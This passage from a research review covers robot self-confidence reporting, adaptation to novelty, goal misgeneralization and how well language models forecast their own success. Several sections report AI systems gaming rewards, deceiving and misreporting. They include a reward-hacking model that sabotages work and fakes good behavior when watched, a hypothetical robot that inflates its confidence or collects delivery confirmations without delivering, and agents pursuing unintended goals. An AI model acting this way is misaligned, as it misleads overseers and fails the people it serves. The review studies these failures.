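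The researchers also tried seven thresholds between 0 and 1. Higher thresholds made the robot reassess more often, which made its confidence more accurate but took more time. Checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds, while a full reassessment, with ten runs of a detailed simulator, took 46 seconds. The target was to reach the goal within 60 seconds of driving, excluding assessment time, so a robot that reassessed too readily could spend more time assessing than driving. Conlon and colleagues suggest that a Mars rover should have a high threshold and a food delivery robot a low one.

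The researchers then demonstrated the whole process ten times with a human supervisor. The robot set off with high confidence, and they put a box in its way. It stopped, reassessed its chances and reported "very bad confidence" in reaching the goal within 100 seconds. The supervisor steered it around the box by remote control and handed control back. The robot reassessed, reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip alone. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew exactly what the reports meant, so the demonstration shows that the system works but not that other operators would use it well.

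The robot identified the box by a printed marker. It could not have added an obstacle to its model without recognizing it. In the rough-ground condition, the robot's sensors could not detect the hazard. The robot could notice that it was behind schedule, but a reassessment would have simulated the rest of the trip on ordinary ground and might have restored its confidence too soon. An accurate new forecast needs a repaired model, and HYDRA and Coltrane searched for one when their predictions failed.

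### What operators do with the reports

The Colorado group also studied how people respond to such reports, something CAML's scoring did not cover. For *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed recruited 155 paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid and could switch at any time between steering it and letting it drive itself. Most of the map was dark until the robot explored it. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself.

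The robot simulated each trip 100 times beforehand and turned its outcome assessment into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". A participant might read, "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The researchers randomly gave participants either these reports or randomly chosen labels, and either a robot that drove well or one that often moved at random. Every participant did some tasks without a report. Each task was worth up to 5 bonus points, and participants lost all 5 for a crash, 3 for giving up and 0.1 for every step they steered the robot themselves.

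Participants had significantly fewer failures with genuine reports than without reports. They also gave up more often, so some of the avoided failures were probably trips they called off. Giving up could still be the right decision, since it was a smaller loss than crashing.

The reports had little effect on participants' trust in the robot. Participants with genuine reports rated its capability and reliability slightly higher than participants without reports, but both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). Both ratings were about one standard deviation higher when the robot drove well, a large effect. Participants apparently based their trust on how the robot drove rather than on its reports. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed's *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022), which covers an online navigation study by the same group, lists increased trust among its findings, so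 the evidence is mixed.

The researchers also measured how participants shared the driving:

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves)

If the robot makes 30 moves and the participant 10, the result is 0.5. As intended, participants steered much more after a "bad" or "very bad" report than after a "good" one. But they tended to follow the reports even when the reports were inaccurate. A system that wrongly reports high confidence could therefore be worse than one that reports nothing, because the operator relaxes when the robot needs attention.

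Israelsen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 255 participants played the supervisor of the doughnut truck. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the gang caught the truck and lost a little if they canceled. Each participant saw the outcome assessment, the solver quality, both or neither. Those who saw both completed significantly more deliveries than the other groups and reported slightly more trust. Israelsen and colleagues consider the small rise in trust a good sign, because the task was difficult and the truck often failed.

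Both studies used short online games in which a player lost a few points for a wrong decision. An operator who supervises several machines for hours may stop reading the reports, or may overrule them after one bad experience. The group's project page *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study closer to these conditions, in which 21 people worked with a live robot while doing other tasks, but the page gives no results.

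### The autonomy contract

An operator with other work to do may not want a steady stream of reports. Guyer and Dietterich (2022), in *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, propose an "autonomy contract". The operator sets a target range for the result, such as a total reward between two values, and a minimum probability of ending in that range, such as 99%. The system works alone as long as its estimate of that probability stays at or above the minimum. If the estimate drops below it, the system has to alert the operator while there is still time to help, which in a battle might mean sending reinforcements.

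The contract works only if the probabilities are accurate. Engineers can train a model to predict the whole distribution of final results from the current state, but such models are often overconfident or underconfident, and nothing guarantees that their errors are small. Guyer and Dietterich correct the model with conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures the model's typical error on a separate set of past episodes.

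The model gives a function F(y | x), its estimate of the probability that the final result will be y or lower when the current state is x. The correction has three steps:

1. The engineers collect n episodes that the model did not train on, known as the calibration set.
2. For each of them, they calculate α = F(y | x) from the result y that actually occurred. An α of 0.05 means that the result was worse than the model expected in 95% of cases.
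3. When the system needs a forecast, it calculates F for each end of the target range and replaces it with roughly the share of calibration episodes that had a lower α.

In full, the corrected probability of a result up to y is

F_cal(y) = (number of calibration episodes with α < F(y | x)) / (n + 1) + 1 / (2(n + 1))

The chance of ending in the target range is F_cal at the top of the range minus F_cal at the bottom, plus or minus 1/(n + 1).

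Suppose the delivery robot has 99 calibration trips. For its next trip, the model predicts a 10% chance of ending below the target range, a 5% chance of ending above it, and an 85% chance of ending within it. But 20 of the calibration trips had an α below 0.10, about twice as many as an accurate model would produce, and 93 had an α below 0.95. The corrected values are 0.205 at the lower end of the range and 0.935 at the upper end, so the chance of success is 73%, give or take one percentage point. If the contract requires 80%, the robot would carry on under the uncorrected forecast but alert the dispatcher under the corrected one.

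Guyer and Dietterich tested the method on two simulated tasks. One was a small StarCraft II battle, with 5 to 20 units on one side and 5 to 10 on the other. The first side gained a point for each enemy unit it destroyed and lost a point for each of its own units destroyed. The enemy received a random number of reinforcements partway through. The other task was managing tamarisk, an invasive tree, along a river with seven sections. In every period, the system could remove tamarisks and plant native species within a budget, and it was penalized for each section with a tamarisk.

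For each task, the researchers generated 10,000 episodes and randomly chose 2,500 to train the model, 2,500 to calibrate it and 5,000 to test it. They repeated this with five different random splits. The target was the range that contained the middle 80% of results. To check the forecasts, they sorted them into 30 groups by size and compared the average forecast in each group with the share of its episodes that ended in the target range. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points in StarCraft II and 0.4 in the tamarisk task.

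These forecasts are very accurate, but the experiments don't show how much the correction contributed, because Guyer and Dietterich did not test the uncorrected model. They list that test as future work.

### Why the guarantee fails when conditions change

Conformal prediction guarantees its accuracy even if the model is poor. The guarantee requires only that the episodes be exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally probable in any order. A robot's trips are exchangeable if it makes them independently under constant conditions.

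If the 99 calibration trips and the new trip are exchangeable, the new trip's α is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the probability that it is among the lowest 20 is exactly 20%. This holds even for a terrible model, because the same kinds of errors affect α on the calibration trips and on the new one.

Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over all episodes. A robot could be overconfident at night and underconfident during the day, and its forecasts would still be right overall. The guarantee also doesn't cover a particular target range that a user picks, so Guyer and Dietterich also had to test their method by experiment. Finally, the guarantee applies to each moment separately, not to all the forecasts a robot makes during a trip taken together.

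The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. Suppose the 99 calibration trips were on dry paths and the new one is in snow. Its result will probably be worse than nearly all the others, so its α is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. On a route where the calibrated forecast is 90%, snow might cut the real chance of success to 30%. If nothing in the robot's description of the state reflected the snow, it would still calculate 90% and would not alert the dispatcher.

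A SAIL-ON trial deliberately breaks exchangeability by changing the rules partway through. Guyer and Dietterich drew their calibration and test episodes at random from the same collection, so their tests could not reveal this weakness. The enemy's reinforcements in StarCraft II varied between battles but followed the same probabilities in both sets, so this variation was not novelty.

The α values could at least show the change afterward. If conditions are the same and the calibration set is large, the corrected α falls below 0.05 in about one episode in 20. Four such results in a row would happen by chance in about one in 160,000 sequences of four episodes, so they would be strong evidence that conditions had changed. This resembles the surprise index, except that the system has to wait for each episode's final result, and the first few failures would come without warning.

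The engineers could then start a new calibration set, but that takes time. Because of the margin of 1/(n + 1), the system cannot guarantee a 99% chance of success until it has at least 199 calibration episodes. Pinto and colleagues' Angry Birds trials had only 100 changed levels each. The method also assumes a fixed policy. If an agent adapts while it collects those 199 episodes, the early ones come from an earlier policy and are no longer exchangeable with the later ones.

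## Whether adapting to novelty keeps an agent on its intended goal

HYDRA repaired its model of the world and the doughnut truck forecast whether it would arrive, but in both cases the designers had specified the goal, and it stayed the same. An agent that instead learns what to pursue from rewards may keep all its skills when conditions change but use them for something nobody intended.

### What alignment researchers want when conditions change

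Distribution shift has been on the standard list of AI safety problems since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. Their running example is a cleaning robot, which could learn habits in one workplace that are dangerous in another. They wanted a robot in an unfamiliar place to recognize that its judgments might be wrong, and then ask people for information or act cautiously.

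Later researchers added that the system should still pursue the goal it was supposed to learn. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents failing to do this. It distinguishes an agent that loses its abilities in new conditions from one that keeps them but pursues the wrong goal. DARPA's 2026 AI Forge agenda includes both this problem and the older aim of building systems that ask for guidance.

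SAIL-ON aimed to build agents that notice novelty, which safety researchers also want. But the agents were then meant to adapt on their own, when a safety researcher would often prefer them to slow down.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

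The reward was correct throughout, but in the training levels an agent pursuing the coin would have behaved identically to one pursuing the goal of going right, so the reward could not favor either goal. The agents apparently learned whichever was easier.

To find out what the agents were heading for, the researchers made the end wall passable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right, so it was not aiming for the wall. But the training method also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward, and the critic rated positions just before the wall highest. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to its estimates. The critic and the network that chooses the agent's actions had therefore learned different goals, both wrong. This matters for tools such as SRI's interestingness analysis, which uses an agent's value estimates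 to explain its behavior, because those estimates may not match the goal the agent acts on.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels sharply reduced goal misgeneralization, and more variation reduced it further. This fix requires the designers to know what to vary, and it sometimes takes more variation to work. In a maze game where a mouse had always found its cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

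An agent can also pursue the wrong goal for reasons unrelated to location. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although half of the keys were useless.

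An observer who knows only that an agent scored badly can't tell whether it was lost or competently heading somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. Under one explanation, the agent is pursuing some reward R. Averaging over all the rewards it might be pursuing, with a prior weight η(R) for each, gives

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

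One test compares how probable a policy's path τ is if it comes from an agent pursuing a goal, p_agt(τ), and if it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that pursues nothing, p_dev(τ). If the reward in the new conditions is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behavior to a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 7% to one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. SAIL-ON's scores include no such test, so two agents that fail in these different ways could get the same score.

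### A respectable score with the wrong goal

An agent with the wrong goal does not always score low either. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and counted how often each agent got the coin on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Their comparison agent only moved right and jumped at random.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Moves right and jumps at random | 55.50% |
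| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Pursues both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal a person picked | 71.70% |

The standard agent got the coin in most levels because coins often lie on the way to the right. Its small lead over the comparison agent probably came from avoiding monsters and obstacles. Armstrong and colleagues saw the standard agent jump against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

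With the agent that always moves right as the baseline, the standard agent would have a PTI of 59.13/(59.13 + 55.50) = 0.52, and the agent with the intended goal would have 0.56. From these scores, an evaluator would conclude that one agent had adapted slightly better and have no reason to suspect that the agents were pursuing different goals.

Armstrong and colleagues corrected the goal with an algorithm called ACE. The agent explored 50 of the changed levels without any reward, and ACE produced two hypotheses about what the training reward had been for. One matched reaching the right-hand side and the other getting the coin. A person looked at an image typical of each and chose a hypothesis. The agent then practiced in the changed levels with that hypothesis as its reward.

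Armstrong and colleagues regard the CoinRun problem as solved, but that seems too generous when the agent still misses the coin in 28% of levels. ACE is also proprietary, so other researchers can't check how it forms its hypotheses. Still, the result shows that a system may need little human input once it has identified what it is unsure about. Coltrane also kept several hypotheses open, but only about the rules of the game, not about its own objective.

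### Why competence can make things worse

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as having misgeneralized its goal only if it could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent skillfully followed it around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. By contrast, when the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

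If a method restored the agent's ability to navigate without changing its goal, the agent would go from failing to navigate to competently pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues list robust capabilities as a precondition for goal misgeneralization for much the same reason, because an agent that breaks down in new conditions can't pursue any goal there.

Continued learning does not remove the danger. Shah and colleagues let an agent chop trees in a world where trees grow back more slowly when few remain. At first the agent chopped so poorly that any improvement increased its reward. Once it chopped well, it usually cut down every tree and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth to zero, the trees died out permanently. The agent's own skill had created conditions it had not experienced before. In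 a long enough SAIL-ON trial, a score over the last 10% of instances would reflect the recovery but not the deforestation.

Shah and colleagues trace such failures to "fixed" features, things that never varied in training. In their hypothetical example, an assistant learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for its user and her friends. During the pandemic it keeps steering her toward restaurants, even though it can predict that she would prefer a video call. A fixed feature is also an unstated assumption, so its disappearance would count as novelty under DARPA's definition.

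### Language models in 2025

Two studies from 2025 indicate that a language model can learn much broader behavior than its training examples show. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as what it would wish for, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class. The code was the same, so the model had apparently generalized from the intent behind it.

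MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage work and fake good behavior. After safety training on ordinary chats, it behaved well in tests that resembled chats but stayed misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as more varied coin positions had in CoinRun. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also helped.

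Neither study is a pure case of goal misgeneralization, because the training in both rewarded or demonstrated bad behavior. The chat training in the Anthropic study comes closest, because it taught the right behavior in one kind of situation and the model did not carry it over to another.

### What SAIL-ON rewarded

DARPA called for systems that act "appropriately and effectively" in novel situations. The evaluation it outlined measured whether the agent correctly identified a change and how effective its actions then were, but not whether an effective action was appropriate. DARPA also asked bidders to explain how their approach would minimize or eliminate the need for human intervention.

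Holder and colleagues take the same view of success. They write that an agent ideally ends up performing better than it did before the change, and that it should balance exploring a novelty against exploiting it. They cite Langosco and colleagues' work only as one of several examples of AI failing where people adapt.

Exploiting a novelty is harmless in a game, so HYDRA was right to collect the extra logs when trees yielded more than usual. Outside a game, an unexpected gain may be a mistake that someone would want to know about.

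Suppose the delivery robot learned its job from a scanner at each door, which confirms a delivery when it reads the label on a parcel. The scanners work only at close range, so a confirmation has meant that the parcel was on the doorstep. The robot makes 40 deliveries a day. One night the university installs scanners that work from ten meters away. The robot notices that confirmations now arrive early and updates its model. It finds that it can get them by driving past each building without unloading, and its confirmations rise to 60 a day. A baseline robot still delivers 40 parcels a day to the doorstep.

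The adaptive robot has an NRP of 60/40 = 1.5 and a PTI of 60/(60 + 40) = 0.6. It detected the change and exceeded its earlier performance, but nobody has received a parcel. The evaluators would discover this if they counted parcels instead of confirmations, but engineers often build the reward and the score from the same signal, so both can be wrong for the same reason. SAIL-ON's games largely avoided this problem. The goal in Monopoly is to win, so a score based on wins measures the goal directly.

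Caution also lowers an agent's scores. An agent that forfeited the first ten of 100 changed games while it waited for advice would have an INRP of zero. The military task, however, gave partial credit for aborting a mission, so evaluators can reward restraint in a SAIL-ON test if they decide beforehand when it is appropriate.

### What safety researchers could use

Much of what the SAIL-ON teams built is still useful for safety. The planning agents keep their goal separate from their model of the world. When HYDRA revises the mass of a cart in its model, its goal of keeping the pole upright stays the same, and an engineer can read both the goal and the model. In the CoinRun agents, the goal was spread through the same network weights as the skills, and the researchers had to infer it from behavior.

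A written goal can still be incomplete. If an agent learned by trial and error to break through somebody's fence, nothing in its plan would have stopped it from doing so.

Detecting the novelty would also have helped in CoinRun. In training, a level ended when the agent reached the far right. An agent that checked its predictions as HYDRA does would have expected the level to end there, and could have reported a problem instead of jumping against the wall. But it would have passed the coin before noticing the mismatch, and it could have concluded only that something had changed, not that its goal was wrong.

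The hidden tests may be the most valuable part. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens. They would like researchers to systematically vary features that stay fixed in training and record how often a wrong goal emerges. A novelty generator is well suited to this. The firewall matters too, because agent designers who knew that the coins would move could add a few randomly placed ones to the training levels.

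The simplest argument for the program is that a competent system fails less often. A vehicle that can't cope with mud will crash whatever its goal is. Langosco and colleagues consider accidents from incompetence less dangerous than wrong goals, since an agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. For today's delivery robots and aircraft, however, accidents from incompetence may well be the larger part of the risk. Wrong goals account for more of the risk as a system gains more power to act on them.

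### Does robustness research mainly add capability?

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers should improve safety relative to general capabilities. They argue that work that makes systems generally more capable shouldn't count as safety progress just because it also makes them somewhat safer, since it may lead to dangerous systems sooner.

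By that standard, most of SAIL-ON's accommodation work looks like capability research, because an agent that recovers quickly from any change is more useful for every purpose, good or bad. Shah and colleagues note that larger models, more data and more computing power often improve robustness too, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to pursue all three.

The standard is harder to apply to the rest of the program. Detecting a change adds little ability by itself, but a system needs to do it in order to stop or ask for guidance. A description of the change helps a person decide whether the old instructions still make sense. SAIL-ON's agents often recovered without detecting or describing changes well, so a team that wants the best recovery score has reason to put less effort into these two abilities, which matter most for human control. Whether this research adds more to safety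 or to capability therefore depends a good deal on which scores the teams try to raise.

### Agents that stop or ask

Some researchers in the program did design for caution. With DARPA funding, Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, and Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, developed a framework that pairs each description of a novelty with a response. Both groups thanked participants in SAIL-ON's meetings. If the agent can't describe a novelty, it falls back on a low-risk default response. A robot that greets hotel guests would do nothing or tell the staff, and a self-driving car would slow down or stop.

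The agent can also ask a person for help. In one example, a car comes across a black patch on the road and asks its passenger what it is. If the passenger says "tar" and the car doesn't know what that is, it asks what to do, follows the instruction and remembers it. A separate module assesses the risk of each decision, and another discards novelties that are irrelevant to the task, such as a strange object in a shop window.

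The design has weak points. Stopping isn't always safe, for instance on a highway, so somebody has to choose the default for each application and perhaps each situation. The default also applies only if the agent detects the novelty. Liu and colleagues suggest that a car could learn to respond by copying the car in front, but copying is how the agent in Shah and colleagues' experiment came to follow the anti-expert.

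They had implemented only a modest example, a chatbot that carries out commands such as switching on a light. When it fails to understand a command, it offers the user a few likely meanings and learns from the choice. If it has no good guess, it asks the user to rephrase. The risk it manages is annoying people with too many questions.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied an agent that can make irreversible mistakes and can consult a mentor a limited number of times. They proved that in general such an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn and advice for one situation also holds for similar ones, the agent can ask mainly in situations unlike those it has asked about. Over time, both the share of steps on which it asks and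 its losses compared with the mentor then approach zero.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Danesh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask a mentor for help. This consistently improved the agent's results, but when it used its internal state to decide whether to ask, it tended to ask only after making a mistake. Further tests suggested that its network did not represent the coin at all. This fits Dietterich's familiarity hypothesis, since the network did not need coin features to earn its reward in training. An agent without those features doesn't register a level with a misplaced coin as unfamiliar, so the change doesn't prompt it to ask for help.

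The habit of asking can misgeneralize too. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables before solving an arithmetic problem. When they gave it a problem with no unknowns, 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering. A system that asks needless questions like this would pass a test that counts questions, but it would frustrate its operator.

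Shah and colleagues' proposal is close to what Armstrong and colleagues did. A system would keep every goal that fits its training and defer to people when those goals imply different actions. If it acted only when every goal implied the same action, it might hardly ever act. If it averaged the goals, the result would depend heavily on the initial weight it gave each one.

### Why no one has computed the user-intent factor

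A system that could estimate how well it had understood its user could use that estimate to decide when to ask about its goal. The Colorado group's Factorized Machine Self-Confidence includes a user-intent factor for this estimate, but Israelsen and colleagues explain why it has not been implemented.

Outcome assessment and solver quality can use numbers that the planner already produces. User intent enters earlier, when somebody translates what the user wants into states, actions and rewards, and that step produces no comparable statistics. Outcome assessment then assumes the translation is correct, so if it doesn't match what the user wanted, the doughnut truck can report high confidence while pursuing the wrong goal.

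Israelsen and colleagues divide the problem into correctness and coverage. Correctness is whether the truck ranks situations and actions as the supervisor would. If the truck loses 100 points per step on the road but the supervisor cares far more about avoiding the gang than about speed, the ranking is wrong. They think inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's rewards from their choices, could help with correctness.

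That method has the same weakness as the training in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues point out that several different rewards can explain the same behavior, and only situations where those rewards favor different behavior can show which is right. A truck that had learned from a supervisor's decisions on quiet days would have little evidence of what the supervisor wants when the roads are dangerous.

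Coverage is whether the model contains everything the supervisor cares about. The truck's model records only where the truck and the gang are. If the supervisor also wants the truck to keep away from a school in the morning, no reward based on those positions can express that, because the model doesn't record the time. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that measures coverage. They say a good measure should rise when designers add a relevant variable and fall when they remove one. It should also give the same result for all of the infinitely many models that describe the task equally well. They speculate that language models could help by questioning users about their goals.

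The gap also affects any overall score. Israelsen and colleagues mention one simple option, reporting the lowest of the five factors. With user intent missing, that minimum could be high for a truck with a good planner, an accurate map and the wrong destination.

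## Whether a machine's account of its own limits can be trusted

Suppose the delivery robot reports a 90% chance of arriving on time before each of 20 trips, and ten of the parcels arrive late. The robot may have misjudged its chances, for example because its records contained no snow. Or it may have estimated 50% and reported 90%, because in training it earned more reward when dispatchers sent it out. The dispatcher sees the same wrong number in both cases. Better data would correct a misjudgment, but it would not make a dishonest robot report its true estimate.

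Trust in a self-report therefore depends on accuracy (whether the system has correct information about its competence), honesty (whether it reports that information) and verifiability (whether anyone else can check the report). CAML worked on accuracy, using four measures that compare a system's statements with what it then does. Its teams could assume honesty because engineers fitted the estimators only to forecast outcomes. Israelsen and colleagues add that the program wanted its measures for agents that did not use competency reports to improve their own performance, so the reports had no effect on the results they described.

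### How an honest estimator can mislead

The Colorado group's self-confidence framework is partly protected against error because its factors check one another and the operator sets the standard. Israelsen and colleagues consider this protection limited because most of the data behind the scores come from the agent's "own rendition of the task". If the doughnut truck's world model leaves out a place where the gang lies in ambush, the outcome forecast and the solver check will both miss it.

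They also warn that someone could design an agent to "optimize" its competence score, and that this could happen by accident if the standard is stated only in terms of the agent's rewards. The truck in the earlier example succeeded on 60% of its simulated trips and had a confidence score of −0.18. If its designers double the reward for arriving, each success earns a net 1,600 points instead of 600, and the score rises to 0.30 even though the truck drives as before and makes no more deliveries.

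Israelsen and colleagues therefore also want objective measures of forecasts and performance. These measures catch an inaccurate estimator but are much weaker against a system that can influence the results.

### Language models that forecast their own success

A language model can use the same network to do a task and to forecast how well it will do. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question, and showed that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Recalling a fact takes one step, but a programming task can take dozens, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the result.

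Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. They asked each model for its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had it attempt them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve. An operator can still use such estimates. If a model solves half of the tasks it rates at 90% and a tenth of those it rates at 70%, the operator can treat a 90% rating as a 50% chance of success. If it rates every task at 80%, the operator can't use the ratings to predict which tasks it will solve.

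In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning a dollar if it solved the task and losing a dollar if it failed. After each contract it accepted, it learned whether it had succeeded. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, which meant that a model that accepted everything would about break even, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract offered.

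Every model kept forecasting a success rate above 50%, whatever its record. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made almost nothing. The models' forecasts cost them money, since their decisions were roughly rational given those forecasts.

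Forecasts made during or after the work were often no better than those made beforehand. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of 499 software repair tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder repair tasks and newer models. They gave a second copy of each model read-only access to the code and asked it how likely the first copy was to succeed. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, studied tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal. They compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models on such tasks, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. The table combines the two studies, and its last three forecasts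 are the success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

| Model | When it made the forecast | Predicted success | Actual success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After the work | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After the work | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After the work | 61% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | Before the work | about 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B (small) | Before the work | about 77% | 55% |
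| Qwen3.5-9B (small) | Before the work | about 80% | 42% |

Kaddour and colleagues found that reviewing the finished work tended to make forecasts worse at separating successes from failures, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. In one case, a model had to add a dark mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the copy of the model that would review it estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, not knowing the exact name of a setting. After reading a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

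Confidence fell during the task in 97% of Claude's cases and 71% of GPT's. It fell about equally whether the attempt later succeeded or failed, so an operator who stepped in whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted most attempts, whether or not they were going to succeed.

Kaddour and colleagues reduced calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success rate, by telling the reviewer to look for bugs. The error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's confidence dropped about as much for good solutions as for bad ones, and a standard statistical correction of its original forecasts cut the error to 0.01. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for solutions that failed, which suggests that the search found some bugs, but the evidence for this is weak.

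On the terminal tasks, a single forecast can be a poor guide to whether a model will succeed. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success on one task, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of 32 attempts as successful, but only one was.

On the easier of their two task sets, Suvarna and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. Always forecasting a model's overall success rate p, regardless of the task, would score p(1 − p) at worst, which is 0.20 for GLM-5.2, 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B. So an operator who knew only each model's success rate on these tasks would have made better forecasts than the models did.

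By December 2026 stronger models than these were available, and they solve more such tasks, which alone will make their forecasts look better. A model that always predicts an 85% chance of success is badly overconfident if it succeeds on 40% of tasks and well calibrated if it succeeds on 85%, even though its self-knowledge is no better. Evaluators who want to measure self-knowledge should therefore pick tasks that the model fails about half the time, as Barkan and colleagues did with their contracts.

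### Training a model to forecast

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to train better forecasts. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, worked through simulated household chores, text adventures and online shopping. At every step it stated its confidence c that the whole episode would end in success. The outcome Y was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the model earned

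1 − (c − Y)²

for the forecast. This is 1 minus the squared error in the Brier score, so on average an honest forecast pays best.

When the model trained on live household tasks, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 and it completed tasks as often as before. Hathidara also found that the trained model recognized from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had much more trouble telling a successful attempt from an unsuccessful one at the same task. Its confidence therefore helps an operator decide which tasks to assign, the question CAML addressed, but is much less useful for deciding when to step in.

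Part of the improvement was also less impressive than it looked, because a formula that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the model's output performed similarly. In tests on recorded episodes, the formula separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.86, compared with 0.68 to 0.85 for the trained model's confidence. After Hathidara removed the influence of both factors, the confidence AUC was 0.63 to 0.81, compared with roughly chance before training, so the model had learned something beyond step count and output length.

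### Whether a model has inside information

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that others lack. A person knows whether she is hungry without watching her own behavior, while others must infer it from her face or words. If language models have privileged access, their reports contain information that no outside observer could supply. Otherwise, another model with the same records could write the report equally well.

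*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test of whether a language model has inside information about itself. A model writes a sentence and then judges whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. Other models make the same judgment from the prompt and the sentence. If the writer has inside information, it should do better than the other models. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the results indicate that the writer relied on surface cues that any reader could use.

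In several tests, models have predicted their own behavior no better than an outside predictor did. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B would answer correctly. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own past behavior and predicted how they would behave in an evaluation. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their measured behavior, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records. Showing the models the exact questions raised their correlation only to 0.24.

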